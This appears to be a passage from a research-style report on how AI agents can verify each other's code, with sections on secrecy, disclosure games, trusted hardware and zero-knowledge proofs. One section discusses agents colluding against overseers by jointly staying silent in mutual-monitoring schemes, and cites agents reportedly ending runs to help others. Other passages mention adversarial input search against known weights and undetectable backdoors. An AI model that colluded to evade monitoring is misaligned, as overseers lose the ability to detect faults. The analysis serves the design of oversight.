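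An agent's owner has some control over this cost. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that the owner could obscure the agent's design to make analysis harder, or make the design easier to understand and even pay part of the tester's costs. Owners can therefore withhold code to different degrees. But if an agent plays many different games with the same code, its owner can't choose the best degree for each. For example, an owner who publishes the code for a trust game can't make it secret again before a zero-sum game.

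### Attackers and the value of a known design

Readable code can also help an attacker find mistakes. The standard reply goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Designs leak, and they are much harder to replace than keys. For a software agent, this suggests publishing the decision rule and keeping only passwords, keys and random draws secret.

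Publishing an agent's design and keeping only a key secret works less well when the agent is a neural network, which has no clear division between the two. Someone who has the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for inputs that make the agent misbehave. The owner can't fix this by changing a password. Keeping the weights private makes the search harder, but the weakness remains, and an attacker who can query the agent may still find such inputs.

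Hiding a decision rule may even harm its owner, as researchers have found in work on how people respond to automated decisions.

### Rules hidden from the people they judge

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people change their observable traits to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant may open extra credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. Most work in the field assumes that people know the rule exactly. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 paper shaped the field, defended this assumption by writing that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to try to reconstruct the credit agency SCHUFA's secret formula.

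*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where people have to guess a classification rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the increase in the rule's error rate when its owner hides it instead of publishing it.

Hiding a decision rule can cause many mistakes that revealing it would prevent. Suppose a bank wants to lend to applicants with a true score of at least 60, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points. The bank sets the bar at 70. If applicants know the bar, everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 inflates it to 70 and gets a loan. Nobody below 60 can reach the bar, so the bank makes no mistakes.

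Now suppose the bank hides the bar and the applicants think it is 67. Those between 60 and 67 inflate their scores to 67 and fail. Those between 67 and 70 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. Because of this three-point error, the bank loses every good customer between 60 and 70. If the applicants had guessed 73 instead, only those between 60 and 63 would have given up, though the rest would have made more effort than necessary.

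Ghalme and colleagues tested this with about 20,000 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, using simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples of past decisions. When applicants had few examples, hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples each, the increase was about 4 points. Applicants with few social connections would suffer most, because they see fewer decisions to learn from.

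The researchers also found cases where secrecy did no harm because the applicants' wrong guesses happened to cancel out the rule's own errors. Secrecy does harm when the bank designs its rule for applicants who know it and then hides it from them. A bank that knew how applicants would guess could adjust its threshold accordingly, but their guesses are hard to predict when nobody has seen the rule.

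An owner can also reveal part of a rule. For example, a technology company might tell job candidates that its interview will cover certain topics, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues study such partial but truthful statements in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) and find that they can work better than full disclosure.

In one of their examples, applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those who start with at least 1.9 are qualified. An applicant gains 1 by passing and loses 1 for each point they add to their score. If the company publishes its rule, the best passing score it can set is 2. Everyone who starts above 1 then gains by raising their score to 2, including the 45% of all applicants who start between 1 and 1.9 and aren't qualified. The rule therefore classifies only 55% of applicants correctly.

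Suppose instead that the applicants know only that the bar is 1.8 or 2, and think it is 1.8 with probability 90%. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 in effort but raises the chance of passing by only 0.1, so it isn't worth it for most of them. Only applicants above 1.9 are close enough to 2 to make the extra effort. The bar is in fact 2, so the rule passes exactly the qualified applicants.

In this example, the applicants already know that the bar is one of these two, so the company would do just as well by saying nothing. Partial disclosure can be better than saying nothing if the applicants know less. Suppose they give a 50% chance to a bar of 1, 45% to 1.8 and 5% to 2. If the company says nothing, the extra effort is worthwhile only for applicants above 1.95, so qualified applicants between 1.9 and 1.95 fail. If the company rules out a bar of 1, the chances of 1.8 and 2 return to 90% and 10%,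 and the rule becomes perfect again.

Such a policy may not last, because it works only while applicants believe that the bar is probably 1.8. If they compare results, they will soon learn that nobody passes with less than 2, and the company will be back at 55%.

An agent that decides which counterparts to cooperate with faces much the same choice as the bank. If it hides what evidence it requires, honest counterparts may fail to supply it, which raises the rate of false alarms in the alarm formula. If it publishes every detail, more defectors will pass the test because they can prepare for it. An agent can safely publish a requirement that only a cooperative program can meet, such as DupocBot's demand for a proof. A requirement that a defector can imitate may work better if it stays partly hidden.

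### When cooperation is the problem

Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma can harm people outside it, although it has been desirable so far in this report. If two shops compete on price, cooperation means that both keep prices high, so their customers pay more. Two CliqueBots could run such a cartel without exchanging messages.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents cooperating against their overseers. Some proposals for controlling AI systems rely on agents checking each other's work and reporting anything wrong. If each agent is individually tempted to report the other, but both would prefer that neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means staying silent. Seeing more of each other's code then helps the agents collude, so the designer would need to keep transparency below the thresholds for cooperation. In the incidents the researchers cite as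 motivation, some agents reportedly ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

The theorem on undetectable deviations implies that mutual silence can't be an equilibrium in definite choices if either agent can switch to reporting without changing what the other observes. The designer may therefore need to hide only one agent's program, or give one agent a way to report that the other can't anticipate.

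Controlling what agents know about each other may be difficult. Two agents that run on the same model may cooperate without reading any code, because they know they are similar. The theorem also assumes that agents respond to their own incentives, but Duclaux and colleagues describe cooperation that seemed individually irrational. Shops that want to collude might also publish their pricing programs voluntarily, so banning mandatory disclosure would not be enough to stop them.

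A designer can hide two agents' code from each other while giving an outside auditor full access to both, because a transparency map describes only what the players' programs see. For example, a competition authority could inspect two shops' pricing programs without either shop seeing the other's. The auditor must not pass on what it learns, and if it is an AI agent, it must not join the collusion. It would also face the same difficulties as any other reader of a large network, including backdoors that inspection can't find.

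When cooperation is desirable, an auditor's access to the agents' code helps them cooperate only if the auditor tells them something about each other. The designer then has to decide which facts the auditor should pass on, and to whom. For example, two delivery companies' agents might need to know that neither will block a shared road but have no good reason to know each other's prices.

### What others infer from silence

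An owner who could prove something about an agent but chooses not to may arouse suspicion. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of agent, which cooperate 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time. A counterpart entrusts an agent with $1 for each percentage point of cooperation it expects from that agent. Every owner wants as much money as possible and can prove their agent's rate at no cost.

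1. If nobody proves anything, every agent receives $50. The owners of the 75% and 100% agents would get more by proving their rates, so they do.
2. The remaining agents now average 25%, so a silent owner gets $25. The owner of a 50% agent does better by proving it.
3. Silent owners now get $12.50, so the owner of a 25% agent also speaks up.
4. Only agents that never cooperate are left, and a silent owner gets nothing.

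Economists call this unraveling, an idea that goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. If it applied to AI agents, owners would have little choice about withholding code, because counterparts would treat any agent whose code was withheld as a defector.

The argument fails if proof is expensive enough. If proving a rate costs $20 in this example, the owner of a 25% agent would spend $20 to gain $12.50, and so stays silent, as the defectors' owners do. At $30, the owner of the 50% agent stays silent too, and a silent owner gets $25. Losing a trade secret is a cost of this kind, so honest owners have a believable commercial reason to stay silent. Ali and colleagues list other obstacles from earlier research: the counterpart may be naive, or may not know whether the owner has any evidence to show. A2A is designed for opaque agents, so a missing proof is weak evidence about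 any one agent that uses it.

Unraveling also requires that those with good news benefit from complete disclosure. The buyer of the software licence would lose its entire gain from the deal by proving exactly how much the licence is worth to it, so unraveling never starts.

Counterparts with only a few possible responses are another exception. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller profits only if the buyer chooses a bundle with an add-on, and the buyer does so when the expected quality is at least 3/4. If every seller with quality above 1/2 proves only that, their average quality is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them. Sellers with quality above 3/4 gain nothing by proving more, because they already make the sale. Those between 1/2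 and 3/4 make a sale they would lose if the buyer knew their exact quality.

Something similar could happen with Bob's robots from the lending game, since Alice trusts any robot that she expects to cooperate at least 5/6 of the time. If the robots' rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, every owner of a robot with a rate above 2/3 could prove only that it is above 2/3. Those robots' rates would average 5/6, just high enough for Alice to trust them all. Shishkin and colleagues show that full disclosure also remains an equilibrium in games like these, so the outcome depends on what the counterpart comes to expect. If Alice assumes the worst about any robot whose exact rate she doesn't know, the owners of the best robots will prove their exact rates.

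All these arguments assume that owners can't fake the evidence. A company that shows one program and runs another can claim any rate it likes, so its disclosure proves nothing, and withholding code is no worse a sign than disclosing it. If owners could easily prove a single relevant fact without exposing the rest of their code, protecting trade secrets would no longer explain a refusal, and counterparts would have more reason to treat it as a bad sign.

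## Giving assurance without handing over the code

Proving one fact about an agent often exposes others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

### An inspection that shows too much

Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the winner of a war takes all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If Country 2's army is strong, it has a 60% chance of winning, so Country 2 expects 50 from a war. If the army is weak, the chance is 20% and Country 2 expects 10. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong.

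If Country 1 offers 50, Country 2 accepts whether it is weak or strong, and Country 1 keeps 50. If Country 1 offers 10, a weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so Country 1 averages 78. Country 1 therefore offers 10 and risks war. If war comes, the two countries receive an average total of 80, instead of the 100 they could have divided.

A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors to assess its army, but they would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. If Country 1 makes a sneak attack on the right place, it gains 10 and Country 2 loses 20, but if it attacks the wrong place, Country 1 loses 20. Country 1 wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose 5 on average, but it would always attack after an inspection. Even if Country 1 then raised its offer to 60, the attack would leave Country 2 with only 40, which is less than it expects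 from a war. So Country 2 refuses the inspection, and the two countries go to war.

Unraveling, in which everyone discloses because silence looks so bad, doesn't prevent this war. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, stresses that being able to prove a fact isn't enough when others can use the proof against whoever provides it.

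### Revealing secrets only to a committed program

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals private information only to a counterpart whose program commits to acceptable behaviour. Suppose the plan is that Country 1 gives 60 to a strong Country 2 or 10 to a weak one, and never attacks the weak point. The countries then proceed as follows:

1. Each submits a program that can examine the other's program.
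2. If Country 1's program is the one in the plan, Country 2's program reveals its strength and, unavoidably, its weak point.
3. Country 1's program offers the planned share and leaves the weak point alone, because it has no instruction to do anything else.
4. If Country 1 submits any other program, Country 2's program reveals nothing and rejects every offer.

Under the plan, Country 1 averages 80. If it instead submitted a program that would attack after a disclosure, there would be no disclosure, and it would average 62 from the war. A strong Country 2 gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak one gets 10, as before. If Country 2 submits a different program, Country 1's program makes no acceptable offer, so Country 2 can't do better than under the plan.

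With three or more players, those who keep to the plan still share their information with each other, which lets them coordinate the punishment. They keep this information from the player who deviated, because that player could use it to soften the punishment.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. An outcome is an equilibrium outcome if and only if every player, given what they privately know, expects at least the payoff they could secure if the others tried to minimize it. The players may coordinate through a shared random signal. The theorem roughly extends Tennenholtz's result for programs that read each other to players with private information.

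Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove what they know. Her theorem also requires outcomes to be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody would gain by lying about their private information. The plan for the two countries fails this test, since a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 60 instead of 10. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement because the program lets Country 2 collect 60 only if it proves its strength. Removing it matters because incentive compatibility sometimes rules out every efficient outcome. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation.

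Verified disclosure alone would not be enough. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied programs that reveal their information unconditionally. Unconditional disclosure makes fewer outcomes possible, because a player who has already revealed a secret remains exposed to anyone who deviates.

The reasoning could become circular, because whether Country 2 reveals its secret depends on what Country 1's program would do with it, which depends on whether Country 2 reveals it. The theorem avoids this by having each program check only whether the other is the program specified in the plan. Like CliqueBot, such a program rejects a counterpart that behaves identically but isn't the same program.

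DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a version, based on Oesterheld's grounded programs, that runs the other programs. A program in this version may need the others' secrets to know what the planned action is, so it can't end the chain of simulations just by occasionally cooperating without running the others. It decides separately whether to disclose and how to act, and all the programs use the same list of random numbers. The chain ends when two numbers in a row fall below *e*. At the first, the programs disclose unconditionally, and at the second, they have the information they need to act.

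This makes the program slower than a grounded program. If *e* is 0.05, it takes about 420 levels of simulation on average to get two numbers in a row below *e*, compared with 20 to get one. The equilibrium is also only approximate, because a player could gain by switching programs, but by no more than about 11% of the largest payoff in the game. Lowering *e* to 0.01 reduces this limit to 2% but raises the average number of levels to about 10,100.

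The theory assumes that nobody can disclose false information, that each program shown is the one running, and that a player can show its program without revealing the secrets it contains. To meet the last assumption, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the strategy code from the private information, or using a secure box. Each agent would place a copy of itself in the box, where the copies could read each other completely but take no outside action. They would report only what they decided, and if a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

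They call the framework an idealised standard that no current institution or AI system meets. Neural networks pose a particular problem because their commitments may be spread across their parameters in a form that an independently trained network can't recognise.

### A referee that reports only a verdict

The simplest secure box is a third party whom both sides trust. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner could give this referee a program that takes one input, green or red. The referee checks what each program does when it receives green. If both cooperate, the referee runs both programs with green, and otherwise runs both with red. The referee then carries out the programs' actions.

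Suppose both programs cooperate on green and defect on red. They both receive green, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a program that defects on green, both programs receive red, and that player gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. No chain of simulations arises, because the referee checks how each program responds to a colour rather than to the other program.

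Each owner learns only the colour and the resulting actions, but repeated verdicts can reveal much more. For example, the buyer's agent has secret instructions to pay up to $900 for a software licence. A seller who could submit one program after another might test whether the buyer would pay $500, then $750, and so on. Ten answers would reveal any limit between $1 and $1,000 to the nearest dollar. The referee therefore has to restrict the questions as well as hide the code.

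Both owners must trust the referee to keep their code secret, to read it correctly and to refuse bribes. With the usual payoffs, a defector gets 3 instead of 2 if the referee lets it through, so it would pay a bribe of up to 1. Under the alarm formula, cooperation is still possible if the referee lets some defectors through, but not if the referee can always be bribed.

Agents can use several referees instead of trusting one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe systems in which several providers repeat a computation and a procedure settles any disagreement, which works as long as one provider is honest. This takes several times as much computing, and every provider needs the program, so adding providers makes fraud harder but also makes a leak more likely.

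The referee's verdict on a program's response to green covers the action that matters, and it is binding because the referee also runs the programs. If the referee only issued a certificate and returned the programs, an owner could replace theirs afterwards. The referee could check even a large neural network's response to one fixed input, but in a negotiation with countless possible messages it could only sample the network's behaviour, like any other tester.

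### Hardware that vouches for a program

A processor can do part of the referee's job. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer controls. A counterpart can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one it expects. The provider can't simply sign a false statement, as it could on an A2A agent card, because the signature comes from the chip.

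Two CliqueBots could cooperate on this basis without showing anyone their code. Each compares the other's attested fingerprint with its own, and if they match, it faces a copy. In other cases, a fingerprint is useful only if the counterpart knows how the program behaves, so the owner must either publish the program or have someone the counterpart trusts examine it.

Attestation's main advantage over cryptographic proof is speed, but it requires trust in the hardware. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing or power use. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, note that attackers periodically break into such hardware, and recommend extra protection against people with physical access to the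 machine. Physical access is a serious concern for agents because the company with the strongest reason to cheat may be the one that houses the computer. If it extracted the signing key, it could forge an attestation for any program.

Stephenson and colleagues propose using this hardware to solve a problem much like that of the two countries. An inventor has to describe an invention to attract an investor, but an investor who understands it may use it without paying. In their proposal, both sides send AI agents to bargain inside the hardware. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which has a fixed budget. If both agents accept a price, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything.

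Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with investment and $400,000 to the inventor alone. Without the hardware, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $400,000. The hardware lets the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor $300,000.

The invention is safe only if stealing it doesn't pay. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among machines from different providers, so that at least *k* of them must collude to recover it. If each provider's breach is detected with probability *p*, and detection brings a penalty *C*, the most valuable secret that is safe is worth

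*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 20% and *C* is $1 million, one provider can protect an invention worth up to $250,000, two can protect one worth up to $1.125 million, and three up to about $2.9 million. The limit rises quickly because the thieves must share the proceeds, and each additional thief may get them all caught. Two providers would therefore be enough for the million-dollar invention. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor should reveal only part of it.

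The agents don't have to be perfect. The fixed budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject a price that is too low. In one of the paper's examples, the investor can still profit with a budget when errors are up to 50% larger than it could tolerate without one.

This arrangement can support cooperation because the attested program carries out the exchange itself, so an investor can't inspect the invention and then keep the money. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same hardware could run both agents' programs and make the payments. If the hardware only reported that an agent looked trustworthy, and the agent acted later from another computer, the report would not constrain what the agent did.

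### Agents that misjudge the evidence

A secure place to negotiate helps only if the agents behave differently in it. A language model can't sense what hardware it runs on, so it has to rely on the text it receives. Before the main experiment in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) let models playing the board game Diplomacy negotiate secret pacts under rules like those of Stephenson and colleagues. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances than they did with ordinary negotiation.

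To find out why, Bottazzi and Park had ten models answer a buyer's question about an invention. Another model scored how much each answer gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The averages come from 2,000 runs.

| What the researchers told the model | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation check passes | 0.47 |
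| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation check fails | 0.09 |

Every model revealed less when the check failed. When it succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. Perhaps the mere mention of a check made some models suspicious.

The models were never in secure hardware, and the checks were simulated. The increase from 0.30 to 0.45 was therefore a response to a false and unsupported statement, which a dishonest counterpart could also make. Newer models may judge such evidence better, but an owner could instead have ordinary software verify the attestation and give the model the secret only if the check passes.

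### Proofs about a hidden model

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a referee or a chip. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The owner can then prove that the committed model produced a particular reply, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

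The checker can verify the model's computation without repeating it. Most of that computation is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. Xia and colleagues explain a standard method called sumcheck, in which the checker sends a random challenge in each round and the owner must answer consistently. Each round halves the number of remaining terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and the checker will almost certainly catch a false total. For operations that aren't sums, the owner proves that every pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

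Producing the proof is much harder than checking it. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to produce a proof for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper called such proofs impractical, but they have since become much faster to produce.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
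| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | The next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors were different kinds. FlashProve's model also needs less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is too much for every message in a casual exchange, but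 trivial for a transaction worth thousands of dollars.

A proof also needs exact arithmetic, but models normally use rounded numbers, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or the order of operations. The provider therefore has to run a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Sable's proofs leak a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

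The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions and correct software. FlashProve's developers verified the main security properties of its protocol in Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

### What a proof of the model leaves open

According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which presents FlashProve, these proofs let a provider show that each response came from the model it committed to. They can therefore expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. A complete proof exposes the substitution in the reply where it occurs, whereas the statistical tests described earlier need many queries to detect a provider that substitutes another model only occasionally.

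But proving which model ran doesn't establish that it will cooperate, because that also depends on its owner's instructions. The proof must cover the instructions too, and the counterpart must know how the model behaves when given them. If the model and the instructions are both public, the counterpart can test this by running them itself. The proof then shows that the owner used the program the counterpart tested, which solves the problem of code substitution. If the instructions are secret, the counterpart knows only that they haven't changed.

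A proof also arrives after the model has produced its output, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is too late to respond to a defection. It can still prevent a defection if the action takes effect only once the proof has been checked, for example because a bank ignores any payment order without a proof.

Partial proofs need care because an agent's decision may depend on a single word. Song proposes a system that takes less computation. It commits the provider to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, then checks a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that changes just under half of the tokens. Lowering this limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much computation, yet one altered word would still fall below the limit. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output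 from the guarantee. That exclusion is reasonable for catching providers that save money by using cheaper models, but not for checking an agent whose whole answer is "cooperate" or "defect".

FlashProve's standard proof checks only one token. The proof fully covers a single-token decision if the model always picks the most probable token, but it is less useful for longer replies. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random choices among tokens, and that a reply cut short passes as complete.

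### Proving that a model has a property

An owner can also prove how a model performs on somebody else's test. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model refuses harmful requests, and what score is acceptable. The owner then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the owner can't adjust the model to fit them. Finally, the owner proves the model's score on those inputs without revealing the weights.

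Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. Those measurements cover the operations separately, so a complete proof would take longer. At 131 seconds each, proving 300 texts one by one would take about 11 hours.

If an agent cooperated in 300 situations drawn at random from those it will meet, an auditor could be about 95% confident that it defects in fewer than 1% of the situations it will meet. That would be ample assurance for many small transactions with the usual payoffs, but it could be worthless for one very large transaction, because the test might not include any that large. Hiding the agent's weights keeps the test private but doesn't make it more thorough.

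Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a buyer who wants a forklift. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little gasoline, then delivers an elephant. Both claims are true, but the buyer didn't think to ask whether the product needed drinking water. Stephenson and colleagues therefore prefer to let the buyer's agent inspect the whole product inside secure hardware, because seeing it makes it easier to ask the right questions.

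Even a well-chosen proof can reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where the news that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without technical details. Similarly, competitors may learn what to try from proof that an agent can do something.

A formal proof about a program can cover every input, which a test never does. Checking a formal proof is a computation, so an owner could in principle commit to a program and prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid formal proof about that program. DupocBot could then have its proof that the other agent will cooperate without receiving the code. This seems realistic for short programs with simple rules. For a large language model, the difficulty would be finding a formal proof at all.

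### Certifying the lines that decide

The two charitable funds could avoid most of these difficulties, because they need assurance only about the few visible lines that restrict the payment to climate charities. A proof that those lines ran correctly would be tiny compared with a proof of the whole model, and secure hardware could attest to them while the model ran elsewhere.

The certified lines must also be the only way to spend the money. Otherwise, a fund could run them in attested hardware, show the attestation, and then empty the account from another computer. To prevent this, the fund could give the attested program the only key to its account, or the bank could refuse any payment without a valid proof.

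Some promises can't be reduced to a few lines of code. An agent that has promised to negotiate honestly could break that promise in any sentence, and no list separates honest sentences from misleading ones. Its owner could prove which model and instructions produced every message, but the counterpart would still have to judge from tests and experience whether that combination produces honest negotiation.
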